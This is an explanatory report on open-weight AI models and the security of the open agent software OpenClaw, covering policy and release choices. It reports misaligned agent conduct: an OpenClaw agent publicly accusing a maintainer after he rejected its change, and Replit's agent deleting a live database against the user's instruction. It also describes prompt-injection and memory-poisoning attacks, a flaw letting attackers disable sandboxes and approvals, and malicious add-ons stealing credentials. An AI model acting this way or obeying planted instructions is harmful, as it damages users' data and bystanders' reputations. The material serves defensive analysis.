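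Closed models have a longer record of misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking with Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. Developers cannot compile such a list for models that people download.

Reported cases are therefore a poor way to compare attacks that use closed and open models. Suppose investigators discover 60% of the attacks that use a closed model and 5% of those that use a downloaded open model. Thirty known cases with the closed model would then mean about 50 attacks, and five with the open model would mean about 100. The real discovery rates are unknown. GLM-5.3's weights had also been public for only a little over three months by early December 2026, and victims often take longer than that to discover a break-in.

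## Security risks of open agent software

Open agent software more often harms the person who runs it than other people, whereas the main worry about published weights is that someone will use a model to harm others. The software doesn't give a model dangerous knowledge, but it does give it access to the user's email, files and passwords. A mistake, a careless setting or a stranger's hidden instructions can then leak or destroy them.

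OpenClaw is the best-documented example, because millions of people gave it this kind of access within months of its release. It has occasionally harmed bystanders too. Willison describes an OpenClaw agent that offered a small code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

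### How hostile instructions reach an agent

Everything an agent reads goes into the same conversation as the user's request, and the model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other text. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by the Singapore regulator IMDA, warns that an agent connected to a company's Slack channel may accept instructions from anyone in the channel. OpenClaw also reads its own logs to troubleshoot problems, and until mid-February 2026 outsiders could write to the logs of some installations. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), the security company Eye Security expected text added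 this way to mislead the agent rather than give an attacker immediate control.

OpenClaw's long-term memory can make an attack last. IMDA gives the example of an attacker who gets the agent to store two instructions at different times, one to gather all the data for financial reports in one place and another to back up any such collection to an outside address. Each looks sensible, and nothing happens until the agent next prepares a financial report. Restarting the program doesn't remove the stored instructions.

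One message can also reach many agents. Microsoft (2026) warned of this on Moltbook, a social network for agents, which some of them read on a schedule. If a hostile post reached 100,000 agents and fooled 0.1% of them, the attacker would control 100 agents, so a model that resists nearly every attempt isn't safe enough for this use.

### Flaws in OpenClaw itself

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, is a small server on the user's machine that checks who is connecting, stores the settings and passes commands to the agent. In late January 2026 the security company depthfirst found a flaw in it. If a user visited a malicious web page, an attacker could obtain the token, a kind of digital key, that controls the gateway. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. OpenClaw released a fix on 30 January, and depthfirst published its report, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys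 (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), two days later.

An attacker with the token could also turn off OpenClaw's requests for user approval and its sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Mav Levin, who found the flaw, explained in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) that the developers had designed these protections to contain a misbehaving model. The protections did not stop an outsider who could change the settings.

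Four weeks later, Oasis Security reported a second way for a malicious web page to take over the agent. OpenClaw trusted connections from the user's computer too readily, and a page could make such a connection through the user's browser. The attack worked without add-ons or unusual settings. The project's volunteers released a fix in less than 24 hours.

By mid-February researchers had disclosed 73 security flaws in OpenClaw, 15 of them found by AISLE, a company that searches code with AI. IMDA cites a count of more than 400 by late April, including over 100 high-severity and over 10 critical flaws. These counts partly reflect how hard people looked, since a popular program with public code attracts many researchers. But OpenClaw also began as a hobby project, and nobody tested its security much before millions of people installed it.

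OpenClaw's security seems to be improving. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The project fixed everything it could act on. The audit was not entirely independent, because it was part of a programme by OpenAI, which employs OpenClaw's creator and supports its foundation.

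Many users also left their copies open to the internet. The Next Web reported more than 30,000 that required no login. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* links to a count of over 40,000 exposed copies, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found over 135,000, many on default settings. The scans probably differ in what they count as exposed. Their totals are equivalent to about 1% to 4% of OpenClaw's 3.2 million users in May. An exposed copy is an easy target, but these scans don't measure how many attackers got in.

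### Malicious add-ons

Like Open Design, OpenClaw uses add-ons called skills, which people share on a public site, ClawHub. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a skill has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious one can use every account the agent is logged in to.

The security company Koi (2026) checked every skill on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. A typical one had a professional-looking page with instructions to first install a "required" program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Another skill was presented as a weather tool but sent the agent's stored credentials to a stranger. By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824.

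Other audits got very different results. An academic one, *ClawdPwned*, found far fewer, while Unit 42 cites a much higher estimate from Bitdefender.

| Audit | Skills checked | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Not given | Not given | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49, "likely" | 1.9% |

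The audits used different methods, the site was changing daily, and a single attacker can upload hundreds of near-identical skills. The 7.7% is therefore a poor estimate of a user's chance of infection, which depends on which skills people install. Koi also sells protection against malicious add-ons. But even the lowest figure, about one in 50, is high for software that can read a person's email.

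Automatic scanning hasn't solved the problem. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June. The three scanners whose results ClawHub shows disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. About 78% of all the skills had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no visible sign that any user had looked at them.

To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they thought needed a human check, the best scanner flagged about 61% and the worst about 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed a check. Skills that need a check are a much broader category than malicious skills. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files hadn't changed since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole site.

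### Default settings and version 2.0

By default, OpenClaw can open any file that the user who installed it can open, including the files that store OpenClaw's own passwords and keys. Users can prevent this by turning on the sandbox. TechSpot noted that the sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026.

The Register, a technology news site, criticised OpenClaw 2.0 for storing passwords and keys unencrypted, and for being easier to install without being secure by default. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Version 2.0 lets those people set it up by talking to it, though they are probably the least likely to look for a sandbox setting.

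The new version fixed some dangerous defaults. It keeps passwords out of the conversation, shows where an add-on comes from before the user installs it, and cancels an automated task's approval if the task's behaviour changes. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the new version also stops an installation that would open the agent to the network without a login. If that check works, it should prevent many new cases of the exposure the scans found.

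Several people can now work with one agent in a shared session. Help Net Security reports that the developers say the sharing controls are not a security boundary, which matters especially for organisations. The United Nations University found that OpenClaw's default session mode put everyone's conversations into one shared context, where one user could see another's files and keys.

### Official limits and Microsoft's change of course

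In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. It also published security guidance for users, cloud companies and developers. Several local governments were meanwhile supporting businesses built on OpenClaw, so the policy was closer to a restriction on sensitive offices than a general ban.

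Microsoft went from warning companies about OpenClaw to launching a product based on it in about four months. In February its security researchers advised companies to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code and not to run it on an ordinary work computer. In March its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called OpenClaw innovative but said that releasing it inside the company would look like "Microsoft launching a virus", according to Reworked. By 1 May more than 3,000 Microsoft employees were using a test version called ClawPilot every day, up from 100 a week earlier, GeekWire reported. Microsoft then launched Scout, a workplace agent based on OpenClaw, as an experimental release at its Build conference.

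Scout partly follows Microsoft's February advice, which was to run OpenClaw in isolation, give it its own accounts and let it see only harmless data. Scout has its own identity, and Microsoft says it treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps passwords and rules outside it. But Scout reads people's email, calendars and company files, so Microsoft is relying on its controls to protect the kind of sensitive data it had advised keeping away from OpenClaw.

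### Openness or wide permissions?

Commercial agents have failed in some of the same ways. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could later leak company data without the user clicking anything. The following month, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. NewsGhana's *Microsoft Debuts Scout AI Assistant Built On OpenClaw* mentions that an OpenClaw agent also misbehaved in a researcher's email account.

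| Failure | OpenClaw | Commercial products | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Planted text in logs could mislead the agent | An email could make Copilot leak data | Models can't reliably tell data from orders |
| Damage by mistake | An agent misbehaved in a researcher's email | Replit's agent deleted a database | Wide permissions with no enforced approval |
| Agent open to strangers | Tens of thousands of exposed copies | Less likely when the seller runs the servers | Users run their own servers |
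| Malicious add-ons | Hundreds on ClawHub | Koi has seen the same pattern in browser extensions | Anyone can publish, with little review |

The first two failures would probably happen just as easily if OpenClaw's code were secret. Shea-Blymyer, an expert Fortune interviewed, said that such systems become more interesting and more dangerous as people give them more access. The other two failures have more to do with how people run and extend OpenClaw than with its public code. A company could sell closed software for customers to run at home and end up with the same exposed copies. It could also host an open-source agent on its own servers and keep every copy up to date.

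These cases don't show whether OpenClaw fails more often than commercial agents do. Outsiders can see OpenClaw's flaws and scan the internet for its users, but a company can fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone. OpenClaw still seems riskier for an ordinary person, because a commercial seller would normally run the server, install updates and review add-ons.

### Fast repair and missing updates

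Public code has clearly helped people find OpenClaw's flaws. Depthfirst and AISLE could study the code without asking permission, and AISLE also wrote fixes. But publishing code doesn't ensure that people check it, and AISLE pointed out that very few of the people running OpenClaw were auditing it.

A fix protects only the people who install it. The Next Web reported in May that a significant share of users were still running old versions and that attackers were still targeting them. Even if the volunteers fix a flaw in one day, someone who updates once a month can stay exposed for another 30. Attackers can also work backwards from the fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Microsoft, by contrast, fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

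Automatic updates would help, but anyone who took over the update system could put malicious code on every machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* advises turning off automatic downloads for programs that update through npm, a public store of code packages, and reviewing each package first. That is sensible for a university with a security team, but automatic updates are probably the smaller risk for someone at home who will never review a package.

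### Who is responsible

OpenClaw is licensed without any warranty. In its announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw wrote "We are not selling anything here" and said that the software belongs to the people who use and build it. In its February advice to companies that host such an agent, Microsoft described the consequence: "you are responsible for the blast radius".

This is fair to volunteers, who might stop publishing if they had to pay for every loss, but it is harder on users, who may have nobody to claim against. The author of a malicious skill is usually anonymous, and the company that supplies the model can say it didn't write the harness. A bystander like Shambaugh is even worse off, because he never agreed to these terms and the agent's GitHub account showed only a pseudonym.

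A company that builds free code into its own product can be liable for defects in that code under the European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenClaw's code caused damage as part of a paid product, the customer would have a manufacturer to claim against, but a user who downloaded the same code from a volunteer project would probably have to bear the loss.

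### Who can stop an open agent

Anthropic restricted OpenClaw in April to save money, but the provider of a closed model can also cut it off for security reasons. For example, the provider could ban an account whose agent is running a scam, or refuse requests from versions of OpenClaw with a known flaw if it can identify them.

The model provider has limited control. A hijacked agent's request to forward an email looks much like a legitimate one, and OpenClaw users can switch to another company's model or run an open model on their own computer. Version 2.0 looks for open models already on the computer during setup. When the model and the agent software both run there, nobody can shut the agent down remotely. Other services can still lock it out, since GitHub can close its account and an email company can block its messages. That would have been the most practical remedy for Shambaugh, whatever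 model the agent was using.

Some people will run both the agent software and the model at home for privacy. Otherwise, as IMDA notes, OpenClaw sends messages, files and emails to an outside model, sometimes without the user realising. But a home setup removes the model provider, the only company that might notice if the agent is hijacked.

### What safer agents would need

Safer defaults have the fewest drawbacks, and only the project's maintainers can set them for all users. They could turn the sandbox on and make users choose which folders to share. The agent would be less useful at first, which is probably why the sandbox is still off. The maintainers could also make the software require approval for payments, deletions and outgoing messages. IMDA warns that an agent can "forget" an instruction to ask first, and a harness might well drop one when it summarises a long conversation. A rule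 that the software enforces outside the conversation avoids this problem because summarising can't remove it.

Isolation limits the damage when other defenses fail. An agent on a separate machine, with its own email account and no saved passwords, can lose only what its owner has given it. The security company Sophos thinks OpenClaw can be run "safely" only in this way and without sensitive data. IMDA adds that an ordinary container may not be enough, because programs can sometimes escape from one. It also says the agent must not be able to change its own off switch or logging. The January flaw showed why, since an attacker who controlled the gateway could turn the sandbox off.

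Few home users will set up a second machine, so operating system makers would have to build isolation in. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced an early preview of a Windows feature that confines an agent's code to its own process with restricted access to files. Even good isolation can't protect data that the agent needs for its work. An assistant that answers email has to read email, and hidden instructions can still get it to send some of that email to the wrong person.

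Whoever runs ClawHub would have to provide checked add-ons, and checking them would be expensive. One of the three scanners labelled 22,862 skills suspicious. Spending 15 minutes on each would take one person about 5,700 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Reviewers could start with the most popular skills, since Xiong and Zhang found that the top 1%, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of downloads. But 41% of skills have had more than one version, and checking one version doesn't guarantee that the next is safe.

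Companies can pay for all this, and some already do. Microsoft passes every package in Scout through its own checked and signed supply chain. According to Maruccia, in *Microsoft took OpenClaw, wrapped it in enterprise security, and called it Scout*, the company also contributed the layer that checks an agent's actions against an organisation's rules, so users of the free version can have it too. Those users still have to write the rules themselves.

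## Choices between full release and none

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. It can let people use the model on the developer's servers, with filters. It can give a few security companies a version with fewer filters, let approved researchers download the weights, or publish a small model and keep the large one private. In a staged release, the developer takes several of these steps in turn and decides at each one whether to continue. Each decision covers who gets access, what they get, when they get it, and which tests the model has to pass first.

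The developer can reverse all of these steps except publishing the weights, so it should do its testing before that one.

### Three zones of risk

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn this into a procedure. The framework is a joint work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It sorts models into three zones:

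| Zone | Judgement of the risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even if someone strips out the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra precautions | Releases in stages, vets users, or hosts the model while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

The same model can be green as a hosted service and yellow as a download, because publication reaches every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds, from ordinary users who copy tricks from the internet to groups with as much money and skill as a developer. These groups also help each other, as when a professional team removes a model's safeguards and republishes it for ordinary users to download. A developer therefore has to judge the weights by what the most capable group could do with them.

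Tse and colleagues give no numbers for the boundaries in their framework and recommend a "holistic judgment", so two developers could put the same model in different zones. They also say little about how a yellow model becomes green. They recommend reducing the risk until it is acceptable, but waiting alone doesn't reduce a risk that comes from what the weights can do. Either the developer has to change the model or defenders have to use the time to prepare.

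### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights. SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers to the company's coding plan could already use the model. The plan starts at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| From | Who | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Paying customers | The model on Z.ai's servers, with safeguards against malicious requests |
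| 14 August | Selected security partners | Sensitive hacking features, in controlled environments |
| Late August | Anyone | The weights, with no control by Z.ai |

Sources differ on the last date. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 28 August. Z.ai may have uploaded the files a few days before making them public.

According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. The American lab OpenAI had done so in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, citing the risk of misuse.

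Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. They write that security partners evaluated the model first, that wider access followed, and that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, which came out before the weights and so can't show how the evaluations ended. Some partners may have had the model before the announcement, but paying customers didn't have to wait for the two weeks of testing.

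### What changed during the delay

Z.ai did not publish the results of its safety evaluation with the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 16 benchmarks, all tests of ability. It gives no refusal rates and no results for a version with the safeguards removed, and it doesn't name the partners or describe what they found.

The card's hacking scores are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench. So either Z.ai didn't change the model's hacking ability, or it changed the model and didn't repeat the tests.

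Z.ai may have improved the refusals. In the tests described earlier, GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's requests to work on an exploit, while GLM-5.3 sometimes refused Anthropic's. But the tests differed, and nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.3 before and after the delay. Anthropic's researchers altered the weights and removed whatever Z.ai had added.

The licence is the only change that anyone can check. At launch Z.ai promised an open-source licence, and GLM-5.2 had come with the permissive MIT licence. The GLM-5.3 licence is close to MIT, but companies that sell access to models and whose corporate groups have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. As noze points out, this condition puts the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

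The clause is poorly targeted as a safety measure. It applies to the largest cloud companies, which can afford to monitor their customers, but exempts small hosts and anonymous users. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under the plain MIT licence, which people had downloaded about 441,000 times by 2 September, compared with about 94,000 times for the full model.

KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, argues that the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. Even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford a machine to run it could already have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. The point about cost is fair, but KIberblick itself notes that no provider can block a model people run themselves. It concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved.

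Z.ai's delay was probably better than immediate publication, since it gave a few defenders a head start. But it looks weak as a test of whether to publish, because Z.ai announced the approximate date before testing ended and never said what result would have stopped the release.

Outside testers could make a pause between hosted access and the release of weights more useful. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published it, and its report on GLM-5.3 also came about three weeks after the weights. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes released preliminary results on the seventh day. A pause of that length is enough for a first look at hacking ability. A full audit would require the developer to lend testers the weights, because testers who can only send requests to a server can't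 retrain the model as an attacker would.

### Five proposals

Most of these choices still belong to developers. In the second half of 2026 people proposed several ways for governments to change that:

- Dario Amodei, in his July reply for Anthropic, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.
- The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would give American labs protection from antitrust law if they publish capable models on a schedule.
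- Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to pay for safer American open models.
- Some US officials have considered limits on Chinese models.
- David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposes a regulator for AI models.

| Proposal | Risk it mainly reduces | Effect on competition | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all capable models | Misuse and dangerous behaviour | Adds a cost that weighs most on small developers of strong models | Publish from a country without the rule |
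| Scheduled releases for antitrust protection | Dependence on Chinese models | More free American models, and closer ties between the big labs | Publish weak models on time |
| Public money for safer open models | Dependence, and accidents by ordinary users | Subsidises rivals of the closed labs | Strip the safeguards, or use another model |
| Limits on Chinese models | Hidden flaws and foreign influence | Protects American sellers and raises customers' costs | Use an American model built on a Chinese one |
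| No special restrictions | Concentrated power and slow approvals | Keeps entry cheap | None needed |

### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. Open weights don't matter to this fear, because the government could train such a model in secret and never publish it. His remedy is therefore to restrict sales of advanced chips and stop large-scale distillation. Open weights do matter to his other fear, that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. The tests are meant to address this second fear.

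He says mandatory testing is close to a consensus, citing recent moves by the Trump administration and industry proposals that would exempt less capable models. But people who agree on testing may still disagree about what to test. A closed model can pass with its filters and monitoring switched on, because customers will use it that way, while an open model has to be safe without them. If testers account for this difference properly, an open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes, and the same rule would then block only the open release.

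That could still be the right result, since the open model is easier to misuse. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models add risk. But he doesn't say in his July post who would set the pass mark or what would happen to a model that failed, and for open models those details matter more than the principle.

David Sacks calls the idea of requiring approval for AI models "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He expects long queues of models waiting for approval and accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means using rules to shut out competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, usually by exempting developers below a certain revenue, training budget or level of ability.

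The exemptions address most of the complaint. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, that would be about 0.003% of a year's revenue for Anthropic, at its July rate of $65 billion a year, and about 1.6% for DeepSeek, which earned $71 million in seven months. A small company with a weak model would be exempt, but one with a very strong model can't be if the tests are to serve their purpose, and several Chinese developers are in that position. Governments could remove much of this disadvantage by paying for the tests, as the British and American institutes already do when they choose to test a model.

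Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite its food safety rules, and although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, diners are still better off. The comparison is a good response to the claim that any regulation kills competition. It doesn't help much with published weights, because they can't be withdrawn the way an inspector can close a bad restaurant the next day.

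The most serious weakness of testing is that a model published in one country is available everywhere within hours. Amodei therefore accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

### Scheduled releases and public money

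The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the United States has too few open models and that American companies release them too irregularly for developers to plan around. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese releases had Apache or MIT licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

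Leading American labs want legal permission to work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Antitrust law makes such cooperation risky for competitors. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving this permission to labs that commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

The trade is clever because it offers the labs legal protection they want, but a lab that values its secrets more could decline. Others could publish models just good enough to qualify. The institute admits that the released models would have to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the labs' intellectual property, and that only a narrow range of models could meet all three conditions. GLM-5.3 has probably made that range narrower. An American model that beats it at coding may well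 be good at hacking too, although the added danger would be smaller now that attackers can download GLM-5.3.

A fixed schedule also gives everyone involved a reason to find the model safe by the promised date, as Z.ai's release illustrates. The schedule would work better if a failed evaluation automatically postponed the release without penalty to the lab.

Hedlin would instead have the government publish targets for performance and safety and promise to pay any American lab whose open model met them, an arrangement called an advance market commitment. Hedlin thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars. Under the plan, federal agencies would also prefer secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed labs could sell distillation rights, which would let open developers legally train on the closed models' answers.

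Payment on delivery is a good way to avoid subsidising failures, but it rewards developers for doing well on the government's tests, which may not be the same as being safe. The harder problem is that no published method reliably keeps dangerous abilities out of a large open model, as discussed in the earlier section on technical protections. Hedlin expects American researchers to develop one, since the country has much of the world's talent and an estimated 75% of its computing capacity. They might succeed, but a safer American model wouldn't remove GLM-5.3 from the internet, and an attacker will choose whichever model refuses least. The scheme would mostly protect businesses and ordinary users, unless the new methods spread to Chinese developers too.

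Hedlin has a better argument about diplomacy. If China alone publishes leading open models, the Chinese government may see an American proposal for open-model safety rules as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. The proposal would be more credible if American companies had to follow the same rules.

### Limits on Chinese models

The case for limiting Chinese models depends on risks to the people who use them. The Manhattan Institute collects several findings:

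- In CAISI's tests of 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, against 8% for American models.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions.
- The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet.
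- The consultancy Booz Allen reported that three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for users who said they worked for the US government.

The last two findings are worrying because a customer might never notice the flaws, but the findings don't show that anyone planned them. Training a model to avoid a political subject could accidentally disturb its other behaviour, and the institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. The institute also suggests that China may have deliberately made its models easy to misuse, but less work on safety would explain the same results.

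A rule against unexamined models in power stations makes sense even without proof of sabotage, but banning all American businesses from using Chinese models would be much harder to justify. Amodei opposes such a ban because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and he adds that it would shield American AI companies from competition. The ban would also be hard to define. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute, and a host could rename a model after a little extra training.

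The US government may also pressure other countries. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the US and China on AI. Such pressure might reduce Chinese influence, but weights already released would remain available. It would also make the global testing agreement that Amodei wants harder to reach.

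### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 53 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

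The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public. These duties come from the Act itself. The EU's Code of Practice, to which Tse and colleagues attribute them, is a voluntary way of showing compliance.

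A developer can also lose the exemption by using a restrictive licence. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial terms. On that reading, Kimi K3 doesn't qualify, GLM-5.3 probably doesn't either, and GLM-5.3-Flash does unless it poses systemic risk.

The Act has a gap where open models are most vulnerable, in the removal of safeguards. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards would usually not take on those duties.

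California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It counts making a model available for "use, modification, copying" as deployment, which includes offering it for download. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires the state's approval before a release. The reporting duty is weaker in practice for open models because their developers rarely learn how people use them.

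California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate which ones those are:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 417 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 40 billion)), while developers who disclose such figures have usually reported tens of trillions. Reaching the EU's threshold would take about 42 trillion. These estimates are rough because the formula leaves out some of the later training, which was extensive for GLM-5.3. Even so, GLM-5.3, an open model with hacking skills close to those of Mythos Preview, seems to fall well below California's threshold. The European Commission, however, can designate a model as a systemic risk for reasons other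 than training compute.

Congress had not passed a federal equivalent by early December 2026. The executive branch has acted case by case, as with the June order that took Fable 5 offline. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Dean Ball calling the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". Such orders work when a company runs the model on its own servers, but they can't recall published weights.

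### China's commitment to openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Some observers concluded that China had chosen open weights whatever the risk.

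Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks people who focused on the call for openness in Xi's speech overlooked what followed. Openness was the first of four points. The second called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable, and Xi ended by asking for better protection against loss of control. Chinese policy has long paired development with security. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. The phrase "open source and openness" also predates today's language models, since it comes from a 2017 plan.

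China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that it didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases also benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to its startups, and putting pressure on American companies' prices while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

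Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close its models once dissidents can use them. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to get through identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to make Beijing do so. If a criminal used a Chinese model against a Chinese bank or hospital, officials would have to weigh that harm against the prestige of open releases.

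Chinese officials could add tests of a model's hacking and biology skills to their existing review system. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that regulators held up some model releases for three to six months in 2023. Companies now go through something closer to registration and have to submit a long list of test results. Most of those tests concern political and social content, so they don't show that anyone has checked a model's hacking or biology skills.

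Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. *China's Mythos Moment* described three ways Beijing might react to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos: let the company publish it, give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret. By Anthropic's measurements, GLM-5.3 came close to that level a few weeks later. Z.ai took a small step toward the second option by giving its security partners access before it published the weights. Neither Z.ai nor the government has said that the government asked for this delay.

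### Business interests and arguments

Axios observed in July that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every new model that people run, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains when customers have fewer alternatives. At the end of July, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

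The pattern has exceptions. For example, OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, and Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models. Neither exception is very strong, since signing the letter required little sacrifice and Amodei's other proposals would slow the same Chinese competitors.

A simple calculation shows how much an interest should count. When a company says something that outsiders can't check, the odds that it is true change like this:

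new odds = old odds × (chance it would say so if true ÷ chance it would say so if false)

Suppose a chipmaker would call open models safe 95% of the time if they were safe and 90% of the time if they weren't. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that they were safe should raise that estimate to only about 51%. If a closed developer would say the same thing 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't, the listener should go from 50% to 80%. These invented figures show why a statement against a company's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it.

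The calculation applies to a company's word, but many of the arguments about open weights don't depend on anyone's word. A developer can't recall published weights, and that is true whether the person saying so works for Anthropic or Nvidia. Hugging Face needed a model that would read its attack logs, and that is true even though its chief executive profits from open models. A speaker's self-interest is a reason to check the facts behind an argument, but the argument still holds if those facts are correct.

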